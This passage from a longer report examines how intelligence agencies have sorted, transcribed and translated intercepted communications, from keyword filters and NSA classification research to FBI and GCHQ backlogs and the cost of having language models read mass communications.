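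A language model can draw up the keyword list for an existing filter. It could suggest synonyms, slang, misspellings and equivalents in dozens of languages, which used to require a linguist for each language, though it would probably do worst in dialects with little written text. Analysts would find more of the relevant messages with little extra effort, and the filter would run as fast as before and use as little computing. But forty ways of writing "wedding" would mostly find messages about actual weddings, and a person or another program would still have to read them.

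## Document classification: sorting texts by subject

Document classification means assigning texts to subjects, or ranking them by relevance, using statistics about the words they contain. One use is routing each message to the right desk. In the mid-1950s, intercept sites were sending the NSA 37 tons of material a month, more than its machines could sort and route.

Unlike a keyword filter, a classifier weighs all the words in a text together, so no single word determines the subject it assigns. The word "attack" counts for little in a message that also mentions a goalkeeper, a referee and a penalty.

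### Comparing two texts

The standard method turns each text into a vector, a list with one number for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose an agency has one message it knows is about a broken water supply, and wants to find out whether two new messages, A and B, are on the same subject. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a vocabulary of four words.

| Word | Messages containing it, out of 1,000 | Weight | Count in known message | Count in A | Count in B |
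|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| water | 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| pump | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| goal | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The weight of a word is the base-10 logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of messages that contain it. A word that appears in every message gets a weight of zero, and rarer words get higher weights. Multiplying each word's count by its weight gives (0, 2, 2, 0) for the known message, (0, 1, 2, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 4) for B.

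Each list describes an arrow in a space with one dimension per word. Texts with the same mix of words point the same way, however long they are. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if the texts have no weighted word in common. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

- Known message and A: (2×1 + 2×2) / (√8 × √5) = 0.95
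- Known message and B: (2×1) / (√8 × √17) = 0.17

A is about the water supply, and B is probably about a wet football match. A filter for the word "water" would have selected both. With raw counts instead of weights, B would have scored 0.82, mostly because it contains "the" so many times.

To sort a stream of messages, the agency compares each new one with its examples of every subject. It then files the message under the best match, or ranks the messages by score so that analysts can start with the highest. The vectors don't encode word order, so "The governor threatened the merchant" and "The merchant threatened the governor" have identical vectors.

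### Damashek's character sequences

Counting words is awkward for an agency that intercepts dozens of languages. For each language, somebody has to tell the software which endings to ignore and which words are too common to matter, and the software counts a misspelt or garbled word as a different word. Marc Damashek of the NSA published a way around these problems in *Gauging Similarity with n-Grams*, which appeared in *Science* in February 1995. Instead of counting words, the method, called Acquaintance, moves a five-character window along the text one character at a time and counts the sequences that appear in it. For example, "THE WELL" gives "THE W", "HE WE", "E WEL" and " WELL".

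Comparing these counts by cosine was enough to group samples of 31 languages by family, but it failed to sort texts by subject because sequences from common phrases like "is the" outweighed the rest. Damashek therefore averaged the vectors of the whole collection and subtracted that average from each text's vector before comparing them. This leaves only what distinguishes each text from the rest of the collection, without anyone having to list the common words. It also removes vocabulary specific to a collection's shared topic. TIPSTER, a text-processing programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had assembled a set of Japanese newspaper articles that were all about joint ventures. After subtracting their shared vocabulary, the method could still separate articles about computers from those about cars or haute couture.

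Overlapping sequences also tolerate errors. "Mujahedeen" and "Mojahedeen", the two spellings that would defeat an exact keyword filter, share four of their six five-character sequences. If noise damages 15% of characters at random, about 44% of five-character sequences survive, but only 23% of the occurrences of a nine-letter keyword such as "detonator" do. A long text still has hundreds of undamaged sequences. Damashek corrupted two days of newswire stories at that rate, and 17 of a group of 20 museum and gallery announcements still stayed together.

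The NSA entered the method in the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC), public tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Damashek's results and those from the following year's tests, which a colleague, Huffman, reported in *Acquaintance*, show what the method depended on.

| Test | What the system had to go on | Topics on which it beat the median system |
|---|---|---|
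| 1994 | Brief descriptions of the subject | 2 of 50 |
| 1994 | Full example documents | 18 of 50 (matched or beat) |
| 1995 | Example documents in a different style from the stream | 3 of 50 |
| 1995 | Short queries expanded by hand, with 10% of characters garbled | 30 of 49 |

Damashek described the second result as on a par with some of the best systems, which is generous for a method that fell below the median on 32 topics. The last row is also weaker than it looks because only four systems entered the garbled-text test, though Huffman reports that garbling reduced accuracy only a little. The third row is the most worrying for an intelligence agency. The examples were mostly news stories, while the stream included government notices and short newsgroup posts. An agency that relied on news examples would have a similar problem, because people who are plotting something don't write like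 journalists.

The comparison worked in any language, but writing a query still required a person who knew the language. For the English queries, Damashek and Huffman added a few related words by hand, such as "nanny" for a question about au pairs. Neither spoke Spanish, so they could do little more than delete words from the Spanish queries, and the results were poor.

### Semantic Forests

Damashek's method can match two texts only if they share sequences of characters. A message about a dog and another about a wolf may have nothing in common. A second NSA project, which Schone, Townsend and colleagues (1997), in *Text Retrieval via Semantic Forests*, presented at TREC, used a dictionary to connect them. The agency's 1999 patent, *Automatically generating a topic description for text*, sets out the steps:

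1. The software looks up each word of the text and hangs the words of its definition beneath it, like branches. It can then look those words up as well, and so on, building a tree.
2. It scores every word, favouring rare words and proper nouns, and passes part of each word's score down to the words that define it.
3. It merges the trees. A word that turns up in several of them collects points from each, and the highest scorers become the text's topic.

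In the patent's example, a text containing "dog" and "wolf" gets the topic "canine", a word that appears nowhere in the text. "Canine" scores 9.6, while "dog" and "wolf" score 5.2 each.

The developers had machine transcripts of speech in mind. If a transcriber mishears "wolf" as "golf", the definition of golf will probably share little with the rest of the conversation, so the mistake gets no support from the other trees. The method needed a good dictionary. The NSA Speech Group's *System Description* lists one with 38,000 base concepts and 100 hours of manual changes.

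Three NSA researchers reported on an improved version in *The Seventh Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-7)* (ed. Voorhees and Harman, 1999). On written documents, 27% of the first 30 results, or about eight, were relevant, up from 19% the year before. On transcribed news broadcasts, the system scored near the median, and it labelled 2,865 machine-transcribed stories in 2.4 minutes.

The researchers also found that matching on the words taken from definitions, the method's most distinctive feature, made retrieval worse, so they stopped doing it. These words could be misleading. For example, when a query mentioned tornadoes "touching down", the software treated "touching" as an adjective and produced "emotion" and "poignant" as topics.

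News broadcasts are also much easier to process than intercepted phone calls. Five years after the TREC-7 results, SIDToday's *Technology to Help Transcribers* (2003), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, described an office working on international crime and narcotics that had more Spanish recordings than its dwindling staff could transcribe. The office was testing commercial software that applied keyword selection to sound, searching the recordings for specified words, in the hope of ranking which to transcribe first.

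### What the public tests measured

TREC's filtering task came closest to an analyst's situation. *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report* (Robertson and Soboroff, 2002) describes a version that used about 800,000 Reuters news stories from a single year. For each of 100 subjects, a system received a short description and three relevant stories. The rest arrived in date order, and the system had to accept or reject each one immediately. It received feedback on a story's relevance only if it accepted the story, so it got no correction when it rejected a relevant one.

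A system earned two points for each relevant story it accepted and lost one point for each irrelevant one. It could therefore expect to gain by accepting any story with more than a one-in-three chance of being relevant. A system that accepted nothing scored zero.

In 1998, filtering systems that started with no examples often did worse than a system that delivered nothing, which would have scored zero. NIST's *TREC-7 Adaptive Filtering Results, F1 Measure* lists 13 entries, and 86 of their 130 scores on the first ten subjects were negative. On one subject, where a perfect score was 660, an entry scored −25,043 because it delivered thousands of irrelevant stories. By 2002 most systems scored above zero, which Robertson and Soboroff called "a welcome result". Systems that began with three examples and learned from feedback also did about as well as those trained on a much larger set.

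A system with a low positive score could still save an analyst most of the reading. Suppose 300 of the roughly 700,000 stories in the test stream are relevant, and a system delivers 450, of which 200 are relevant. Its score is 150 out of a possible 600. The analyst opens about ten stories a week instead of 15,000, but more than half are irrelevant, and the analyst never sees 100 of the 300 relevant ones. The analyst still has to read all ten, and mark each one if the system is to improve.

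Half of the 2002 subjects were combinations of two categories that Reuters editors had already assigned to their stories, which took less work than having people judge relevance. The systems did far worse on these. One suggested reason is that the editors were only required to give each story one category and added a second when it stood out. Many stories that belonged in both categories therefore had only one label, and classifiers learn from such errors as well as from correct labels.

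DARPA also sponsored Topic Detection and Tracking, a programme on following events through a stream of news. *Topic Detection and Tracking Pilot Study*, by Allan, Carbonell and colleagues, lists its three tasks: dividing the stream into separate stories, spotting the first story about a new event, and finding later stories about an event from a few samples. The second is the most attractive to an agency that wants warning of something new, since it needs no examples. On the third, *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines*, by Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues, concluded that systems were doing about as well as ordinary retrieval methods would predict. Good scores did not always carry over into practice. In *Taking Topic Detection From Evaluation to Practice*, Allan, Harding and colleagues report that the approach that had worked best for them in the evaluations produced "garbage" clusters when they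 deployed it, and they had to go back to a different one.

### Filing the three messages

The invitation and the plot contain the same words, so they have the same vector and get the same score against any example. A classifier would probably file both under weddings or family news. If the agency discards family news to save its analysts' time, it would discard the plot too. Giving the classifier Naseer's and Zazi's emails as examples of coded plotting would not help much, because it would then flag messages about weddings.

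A classifier would handle the complaint better. Trained on a few dozen grievances about local officials, it would treat "governor", "town" and "money" as evidence that the message belonged with them, and "killing" would no longer determine the result. It could find the message without anyone having guessed the wording. But it would also put "This governor is saving our town. The money for the well is here" under the same subject, because most of the words are the same. A government looking for its critics would have to read the messages sorted under that subject to separate critics from admirers.

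All three messages are also very short. The invitation has 95 characters in English, not counting punctuation, while the magazine articles in Damashek's main accuracy test each had at least 1,000. A few dozen characters and a reference sample are enough to identify the dialect, but 95 characters are not much for judging the subject. Semantic Forests would also need a dictionary of the dialect, which may not exist. Both methods, like a keyword filter, need a transcript of the voice recordings.

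### Subject without meaning

Damashek distinguished a text's topic from its meaning and considered it an advantage to sort by topic alone, "deferring the appreciation of meaning to a late stage of processing". At the NSA in 1995, people carried out that late stage.

A person also had to start by finding examples of each subject, and an agency has none for a threat it has not yet seen. Grouping similar texts needs no examples, but someone then has to work out what each group is about. Software could help by listing a group's characteristic words. In one 1995 test, Huffman and Damashek used such lists to pick out whole groups of documents, mostly without opening any, and spent less than ten minutes per topic on average. They beat the median on 10 of 25 topics.

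The classifier produced a label or a number. From a score of 0.6 under "local government", an analyst could tell that a message was worth opening, but not who was angry, about what, or whether the sender was joking.

A classifier also could not follow instructions, which a language model can do. TREC's queries often explained in plain English what should and should not count as relevant. The Semantic Forests team's software deleted stock phrases such as "would not be considered relevant" from a query, then treated the query as another document. Any words describing unwanted documents would then have counted in favour of those documents.

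## Transcription and translation

Keyword filters and classifiers work on text, so a phone call has to be transcribed before they can process it, and a call in a foreign language also has to be translated before most analysts can use it. A linguist usually does both at once, for example by listening in Pashto and typing a summary in English. Engineers developed automatic transcription and automatic translation separately, so an agency can have an accurate transcript of a call but no one on hand who can read it.

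### How short the FBI was of linguists

The clearest public figures come from the FBI. They cover recordings made mostly under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, usually by court order against particular people the bureau had already decided were worth listening to.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published the first two audits, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004) and *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005). A third, Report 10-02, followed in October 2009, and the ACLU of Massachusetts summarises its main totals.

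| Audit | Period covered | Hours of audio collected | Hours nobody reviewed | Share | Linguists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | October 2001 to December 2003 | 1,675,268 | 499,611 | 30% | 1,214 |
| 2005 | October 2001 to March 2005 | 2,589,918 | 707,742 | 27% | 1,338 |
| 2009 | 2003 to 2008 | 4.8 million | 1.2 million | 25% | 1,298 |

The last row also includes criminal cases from 2005 onwards. All the totals are rough. In 2009 the FBI still had no automated way to measure how much material it was collecting for translation, according to the Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges in the Department of Justice* (2009).

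The FBI tried to keep up by hiring more linguists. It had 883 in 2001 and 1,214 by April 2004, a 37% rise, while its language budget roughly tripled. But between the 2001 and 2003 financial years, the audio it collected rose by 45% in the languages it associated with counterterrorism and by 61% in those it associated with counterintelligence (mainly the pursuit of foreign spies). A public appeal in September 2001 brought more than 20,000 applications within a month. Language tests, polygraphs and background checks eliminated over 90% of the people the FBI processed, and those who passed waited about 13 months. Glenn Fine, the inspector general responsible for all three audits, told Congress in *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2010) that by 2008 the wait was 19 months and the bureau met its hiring target in only two of 14 critical languages.

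The FBI's planning standard was that one full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. At that rate, the counterterrorism and counterintelligence material from the 2004 financial year needed about 820 people. The FBI had over 1,200 linguists, but about two-thirds were contractors, who worked an average of 29 hours a week on these cases, and the linguists also had to cover criminal cases. They were not interchangeable either, since extra Spanish linguists could not help with recordings in Pashto. In March 2005 the FBI had reached its target staffing in 23 of 52 languages. Part of the shortage was therefore a mismatch between the languages the linguists knew and the languages the FBI needed. A machine that handles many languages can relieve that mismatch even if it is worse than a good linguist in each of them.

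### What the backlog contained

Counterintelligence recordings made up about 95% of the unreviewed audio in the 2005 audit and 1.1 million of the 1.2 million unreviewed hours in the 2009 audit. The FBI's policy was to review all its counterterrorism audio, but it stored much of the counterintelligence audio in case a later lead made it relevant. The Department of Justice (2010) told Congress that there was too much counterintelligence audio to review in full, and that it expected some lower-priority recordings never to be reviewed. Some of the audio was noise or modem tones that the recording equipment could not reliably filter out.

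The size of the counterterrorism backlog is disputed. The FBI's raw data for September 2008 showed 47,000 hours, but the bureau reduced this to 4,770 by excluding duplicates, closed cases and recordings in English from its main storage system. Fine thought the true figure lay between the two. Even a smaller backlog can include important recordings. In March 2005, when the FBI put this backlog at 8,354 hours, 72% of it came from cases in the second-highest of five priority levels, though none came from the highest.

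So the unheard quarter is a poor measure of missed warnings. It does show that listeners were falling behind even under targeted surveillance, where someone had chosen every line to tap.

Text was a different matter. The FBI reviewed all 4.8 million pages of faxes and paper documents it collected from 2006 to 2008. It left 31% of its electronic files unreviewed, or 14.2 million out of 46 million, but Talking Points Memo's *IG Report* notes that 72% of the unreviewed ones were in English. That is about ten million files that no translator, human or mechanical, would have helped with. (Accounts of the audit differ on the dates. Savage (2009), in *F.B.I. Is Slow to Translate Intelligence, Report Says*, places the 46 million files in 2008 alone.)

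Recordings also arrived late. FBI policy in 2004 was to review al-Qaeda recordings within 12 hours of interception. That April, 36% of those that field offices forwarded to the translation centre at headquarters took more than 12 hours to arrive. Faster translation would not have shortened that delay.

In the best-known delay, the NSA intercepted two Arabic messages on 10 September 2001 but did not translate them until 12 September. In English, they read roughly "Tomorrow is zero hour" and "The match begins tomorrow." Neither named a place, target or method, so a prompt translation might have caused alarm but little else.

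### Machine translation before language models

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the organisers had chosen sentences that fit both. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought useful machine translation might be five years away, or perhaps three.

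In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the government bodies funding machine translation research, including the CIA, that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It also found no shortage of translators. American funding for the research then largely ended. ALPAC was probably right about Russian scientific writing, the material it mostly considered, but its finding about translators was of little use to an agency with many Pashto recordings to translate.

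Rough machine translation was still useful because it was often enough to show whether a document was about farm machinery or torpedoes, so linguists could concentrate on the relevant documents. The US Air Force began running a program called Systran on Russian technical literature in 1970. Around the turn of the century, the NSA's CyberTrans gave analysts access to several translation programs through a single service.

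Translation next improved when researchers dropped the handwritten rules. Around 1990, IBM researchers began using texts that already existed in two languages, such as the records of the Canadian parliament, to estimate the probability that one word or phrase translates another. Google used this statistical method to offer Arabic translation in 2006. In 2016 it started moving to neural networks, which handle the sentence as a whole and produce much more natural English. By the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, Meta had released a system that translated among 200 languages.

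An agency in early 2022 could therefore already produce readable draft translations of ordinary text in most widely written languages, cheaply and in bulk. This ability predates chatbots, which derive partly from translation research. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network inside today's language models, in 2017 and first tested it on translation.

### Finding a word in a recording

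Speech took longer. In 2003, the NSA office with too many Spanish recordings was still only testing word-search software. The agency introduced a prototype called RHINEHART to its analysts in 2004. According to SIDtoday's *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (2006), the prototype led to a first generation of tools built around commercial software from the start-up Nexidia.

Software of this type can find a word without transcribing the call, by a method called phonetic search:

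1. The software cuts the recording into very short slices and estimates, for each one, how likely it is to contain each of the language's speech sounds. It stores these estimates as an index.
2. An analyst types a word, and the software converts it into a sequence of sounds.
3. The software slides that sequence along the index and scores how well it fits at each point.
4. It lists the places where the score passes a threshold, best first, and the analyst listens to those.

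Phonetic search keeps the probabilities of different sounds, whereas a transcript records only one choice of word. Suppose the complaint about the town's well is a phone call in English, and the line crackles during the word "well". The software gives a probability of 0.7 to an initial "w" and 0.8 to a final "l". For the vowel, it gives 0.5 to the one in "will" and 0.4 to the one in "well". Multiplying these gives 0.28 for "will" and about 0.22 for "well". A transcriber that picks the more probable word writes "The money for the will is gone," which is a plausible sentence about an inheritance. Searching that transcript for "well" would miss the call, but a phonetic search for "well" with a threshold of 0.2 would find it. A phonetic search for "will" would also return the call.

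Phonetic search thus has higher recall but lower precision. It does badly with short words because their sounds occur inside many other words. In American English, for example, "Obama" contains all the sounds of "bomb". Long words and names work much better, and they don't have to be in a dictionary, because the analyst supplies the spelling and the software works out the sounds. SIDtoday's examples of search terms include "hydrogen peroxide" and the name of Pakistan's president, Musharraf.

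The NSA's tool could check calls against a list of words as they arrived or search months of old calls, because its index held every sound in a call, not just the words of interest at the time.

SIDtoday describes one success in which analysts used RHINEHART to search Persian traffic for "negotiations" or "America" and found a call where an important Iranian target discussed the formation of the new Iraqi government. According to the newsletter, the call was then transcribed verbatim. The analysts had to know the Persian for what they wanted, and someone who understood Persian had to work on the calls the search returned. RHINEHART changed which calls the linguists heard, but the work on each call stayed much the same.

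### VoiceRT and SPIRITFIRE

VoiceRT applied word search on a larger scale. The NSA planned to have it running in Baghdad in September 2006, as part of a programme to shorten the time between intercepting a communication and being able to act on it. The agency designed VoiceRT to index and tag a million "cuts", or segments of intercepted audio, every day. It could also help identify the language, dialect and speaker.

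If the average cut lasted one minute (an invented figure), a million cuts a day would come to about 16,700 hours of audio. Listening to all of it would take about 6,100 full-time linguists at the FBI's rate, more than four times as many as the FBI ever reported having. VoiceRT made the recordings searchable, as HARVEST had done for text forty years earlier, but it did not interpret what was said.

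The successor was apparently called SPIRITFIRE. The 2013 US intelligence budget, which Snowden leaked, describes a sturdier system that combined keyword search with transcripts of both sides of a conversation. By then the NSA was turning at least some speech into text. In The Intercept's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* (2015), Thomas Drake, a former NSA executive who became a whistleblower, explained that "there weren't enough ears" and that analysts could search even an imperfect transcript.

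How widely the NSA used these tools is unclear. Democracy Now! reported that the leaked documents indicated frequent use in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico but did not establish how many of Americans' calls the agency transcribed. When asked about the technology in 2015, Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' chief lawyer, would not acknowledge that it existed.

The accuracy of intelligence agencies' speech recognition is hard to establish. In a 2009 assessment quoted by The Intercept, GCHQ complained that the main American evaluations of speech recognition, which the NSA had helped to steer, were not public. Outsiders have to judge from recordings researchers can share, and few of those are covert recordings of people who suspect someone is listening.

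### Word error rates

The usual score for a transcript is its word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "The money for the well is gone" and the software writes "will" instead of "well", one word out of seven is wrong, a rate of 14%. Writing "a well" instead of "the well" gives the same rate but does no harm, so the rate measures how many mistakes there are, not which ones matter.

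Small differences in the rate add up. The wedding message has 17 words in English. If each word independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the whole message comes through clean 42% of the time. At 20% it comes through clean about 2% of the time. (Real mistakes bunch together where the line is bad, so the true figures would be higher.)

Software could transcribe English phone calls about as accurately as professionals before today's chatbots existed. In 2016 Microsoft tested its software against professional transcribers on two standard sets of recorded calls. The professionals got 5.9% of the words wrong when strangers discussed a set topic and 11.3% when friends and relatives chatted freely, and the software did about as well as they did on each set. The 11.3% figure is more relevant to surveillance, because people who know each other mumble, interrupt and leave things out. It also gives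 an idea of how accurate a transcript treated as correct can be for such calls.

Accuracy in other languages depends largely on how much recorded speech developers can find. OpenAI estimated in 2022 that the error rate of its Whisper system halved with every sixteenfold increase in training data for a language. By that estimate, if Whisper got 10% of words wrong in one language, it would get about 40% wrong in a language with 1/256 of the data. Most of the world's languages have very little transcribed speech.

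Transcription systems have since expanded to many more languages. In November 2025 Meta released a system that transcribes more than 1,600 languages, and Meta reported that it gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. In the other 350 or so, the error rate is 10% or more. Even a 10% rate can affect many words, because a single wrong character makes the whole word wrong. If the errors were spread at random, about four in ten five-letter words would contain at least one.

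Dialects can be a problem even within a major language. Software trained mainly on broadcast Arabic is far less accurate on the Arabic people speak at home. In tests published in 2024, Whisper got more than half the words wrong in Moroccan, Algerian and Mauritanian Arabic. Some of these errors were only spelling differences, because the dialects have no standard spelling, but a keyword filter would still miss those words.

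Speech that mixes languages is also harder for software to transcribe, though a bilingual linguist would follow it easily. Whisper, for example, assigns one language to each 30-second segment of audio. If a caller in Algiers starts a sentence in Arabic and finishes it in French, the software may write the French as Arabic-sounding nonsense or translate it without indicating that it has done so.

Systems have improved quickly, so the older of these figures are more reliable for identifying which languages lag than for estimating how many mistakes an agency's software would make at the end of 2026. Telephone audio in an unwritten dialect combines most of the known difficulties, and agencies are also least likely to have a linguist to spare for it.

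### What language models added to translation

In 2023 ChatGPT translated worse than conventional translation software in more than four-fifths of about 200 languages, and did especially badly in African languages, though it was already competitive in widely written ones. By 2024 general-purpose language models were among the best entries for most of the language pairs in the field's main annual contest. For an agency interested in Russian or Mandarin text, the gain over the software of 2022 is real but fairly modest, since that software was already good.

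The larger gain comes from using context and explaining the translation. Older programs translated one sentence at a time, while a language model can use the whole conversation, a list of the people mentioned in it and a note on local slang to decide what a word probably means. In the call about the town's well, it might spot that "will" makes no sense beside a pump and a governor. It can also explain a joke, offer two readings of an ambiguous phrase, or answer an analyst's question about why the caller used a formal word for "you".

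FBI linguists did more than translate. The 2004 audit called them "the first line of analysis", because they decided which conversations an agent would hear about. They had to recognise code words and pick up hints from people who suspected a wiretap. They marked everything else "Not Pertinent", and until the end of 2004 the FBI's quality rules did not require anyone to check a sample of those decisions. Translation software could not have taken over that judgement. A language model can attempt it, which is one reason to treat it as more than a faster translator, but it may not judge well.

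A language model's mistakes are also harder to notice. When older programs failed, they produced broken English, which warned the reader to be careful. A language model tends to produce smooth sentences even when the translation is wrong. Speech systems built in a similar way have the same fault. Researchers who tested Whisper in 2023 found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken, more often when the speaker paused for a long time. An agency whose recordings include hours of silence, static and modem tones should expect a lot of invented conversation unless it removes those sections first.

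Errors in transcription also carry over into translation. If the transcript wrongly has "will", a faithful translation has "will" too, and an analyst reading it in English has no reason to go back to the recording. Some newer models translate speech directly, which avoids errors from an intermediate transcript but leaves no text in the original language for a linguist to check.

### The three messages, typed and spoken

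A language model would have some trouble with all three messages if they were typed, because the dialect has little written text to learn from. If the dialect resembles a larger language, the model can draw on that language and will probably produce a usable draft. The invitation and the plot will then correctly come out as the same English sentence, because making the plot sound more sinister would add meaning that the original doesn't contain.

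The complaint is easier to mistranslate. "This governor is killing our town" is a figure of speech, and a dialect may express the same complaint with an idiom that looks like a threat when translated word for word. Older software would usually translate it literally. A language model is more likely to recognise the idiom, but it may still miss it in a dialect that was rare in its training data, and the English will read well whether or not the translation is right.

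Voice recordings are harder to process. Software needs transcribed examples to learn a dialect's sounds, and the people best able to supply them are the linguists the agency is already short of. Those linguists may accomplish more by spending a few weeks correcting a machine's transcripts than by listening to calls themselves, because the machine can then process every later recording. An agency with a large store of intercepted conversations has an advantage over any university, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly found when it trained a language model on intercepted Arabic. For a dialect that only a few thousand people speak, even the agency's files may not contain enough recordings, and then having a linguist listen to the calls is still the best method.

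## Analyst attention: how much went unread, and what machine reading costs

Even when a message is in plain English and gets past every filter, someone still has to read it. Leaked British documents give some idea of how often messages went unread, even when the sender was a named suspect.

### What British agencies left unread

PRESTON was a British programme for intercepting the calls, text messages and internet data of people and organisations in the UK. It was targeted collection, because a minister had signed a warrant for each target. The Intercept's *Preston Study* (2016) reproduces GCHQ slides covering 1 November 2008 to 30 April 2009. In those six months, staff viewed only 3% of what PRESTON collected, which The Intercept puts at more than five million communications.

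Staff viewed 150,000 of the five million items, or three per cent, and left 4.85 million unviewed. About 27,600 items arrived each day, and staff opened roughly 830 of them. The slides call this "of concern" because the agencies had a warrant for all the material.

The 3% figure is probably too low, because GCHQ's statistics did not count views in some databases, including XKEYSCORE. Even if the uncounted views were four times as numerous as the counted ones, 85% would still have gone unread. According to the slides, most of the reporting on the G20 summit in London that April came from PRESTON, so whoever chose what to read apparently chose fairly well.

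MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had the same problem. In February 2010 it prepared a draft for the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, *Digint Narrative* (published by The Intercept in 2016). The draft states that MI5 could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully", and that this created a real risk of missing life-saving intelligence it already had. It also proposes doubling collection by the end of the next financial year.

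A second MI5 paper, *Digint Imbalance* (published by The Intercept in 2016), explains what this meant for investigators. Outside the highest-priority cases, they received raw, unfiltered data and often did not fully assess it because doing so took too long. Summarised transcripts of phone calls were likely to give them more intelligence for less effort. The paper calls for enough capacity to assess everything MI5 collected "to at least an acceptable minimum level", a task well suited to language models.

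MI5 was asking for money when it wrote these papers, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. The PRESTON slides came from a routine set of statistics and are harder to dismiss on those grounds. MI5's director general later said in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2011–2012* that, before the investment, more than half of the material MI5 collected went unprocessed. The director general called that "a nightmare" and would rather not have had the intelligence at all.

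MI5 completed the programme in April 2011 and, according to the committee, could then process far more, using the software of the time. But material can be processed without being read, and the committee published no figure for how much staff opened afterwards.

### The price of machine reading

The cost of having a model read everything is easy to estimate, within a factor of ten or so. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

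- Four characters of English make one token.
- For every 100 tokens of messages, the model also reads 10 tokens of instructions and writes 10 tokens of notes. A 500-character message gets a note of about nine words.
- The agency pays the list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*. The cheap model is Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. The strong one is Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40.
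- A person gets through 250 tokens a minute (about 190 words), including the time to decide whether a message matters, and costs $50 an hour. The hourly rate comes from Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, who calculated it for an FBI agent working 2,600 hours a year.

Reading a million tokens of messages then costs $0.16 with the cheap model, $12.80 with the strong one and about $3,300 with a person.

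The first workload is the seven million messages of 500 characters reported for HARVEST in the 1960s. The second is PRESTON's five million items. GCHQ's mix of calls and texts is unknown, so the estimate uses 1,000 tokens per item, which is about five minutes of conversation and more than a text message would usually need. The third is one day's traffic in a city of one million people who each send 50 messages of 100 characters.

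| Workload | Tokens of messages | Cheap model | Strong model | Hours for people | Cost of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARVEST's run | 875 million | $140 | $11,200 | 58,000 | $2.9 million |
| PRESTON, six months | 5 billion | $800 | $64,000 | 333,000 | $16.7 million |
| The city, one day | 1.25 billion | $200 | $16,000 | 83,000 | $4.2 million |

People cost about 260 times as much as the strong model and 21,000 times as much as the cheap one. OpenAI charges the same as Anthropic for its cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, and a quarter more for its strong one, GPT-6 Astra, so the result doesn't depend on one company's prices. Anthropic halves its prices for work it can process in batches, so an agency that can wait pays less.

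The cheap model would read the whole city's messages for $73,000 a year, a little over half the cost of one FBI agent. The same work would take about 11,700 human readers, or 1.2% of the population. East Germany came close to that proportion, with 1% of its population serving as informants on top of the Stasi's full-time staff, according to OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak's post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026).

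If an agency used the cheap model to read the city's messages and passed the most interesting 1% to the strong one, the bill would be $360 a day.

Several things would push the real bill up.

Strong models often reason in writing before they answer, and customers also pay for the tokens in that reasoning. If Fable wrote one token of reasoning for every token of messages it read, it would cost about four times as much.

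Calls need transcribing before a model can read them. If a million of PRESTON's items were five-minute calls, they would come to about 83,000 hours of audio. At an assumed ten cents an hour, transcription would cost about $8,300, ten times the cost of reading everything with the cheap model.

Messages also refer to earlier messages. A model can't work out where "same place as last time" is without the earlier messages. If it reread everyone's previous 29 days of messages every day, the city's bill for the cheap model would rise from $200 to about $3,800. If it reread only its own notes on those days, the bill would rise to about $560, but an early mistake could carry forward for a month.

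The largest uncertainty in the cost is where the model runs, because no agency would send secret intercepts to a public website. OpenAI charges 10% more for service that meets the US government's FedRAMP security standard, but top-secret material needs separate machines, which cost money even when idle. The list price is still a fair guide to the order of magnitude. Even if an agency paid ten times as much for everything, reading the city's messages would cost less than a thousandth of what it would cost to have people read them.

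Prices have also been falling. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported. That model's successor costs half that, so the input price of OpenAI's cheapest current model fell about tenfold within the year.

### A published estimate for cameras

The best-known published estimate is for video and comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, from March 2026, puts the cost of processing every surveillance camera in America at about $30 billion a year. It assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of ten cents per million tokens. The arithmetic is right, since each camera would produce about 3.15 billion tokens a year at a cost of $315, or $31.5 billion for all 100 million.

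Reading text is far cheaper. At the city's rate of 7.3 cents per person, the cheap model could read the messages of 340 million Americans for about $25 million a year, less than a thousandth of the bill for the cameras. Agencies already had more practice collecting communications than any other part of people's lives, and communications are also the cheapest part for a machine to examine.

Dwarkesh also assumes that any given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper each year, an extrapolation that would bring the camera estimate down to $300 million by 2028. Nine months later, the cheapest models from Anthropic and OpenAI still cost the ten cents per million tokens that he used, though they may well be better than what that price bought in March. The text estimate doesn't depend on prices falling further, because the sum is already trivial for a government.

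### Protection by accident

Low prices matter for privacy because of an argument that writers on surveillance have made in several forms:

1. Agencies collected far more than their staff could read.
2. The harm to the people in the collection came mainly from being read.
3. Language models can read nearly all of it.
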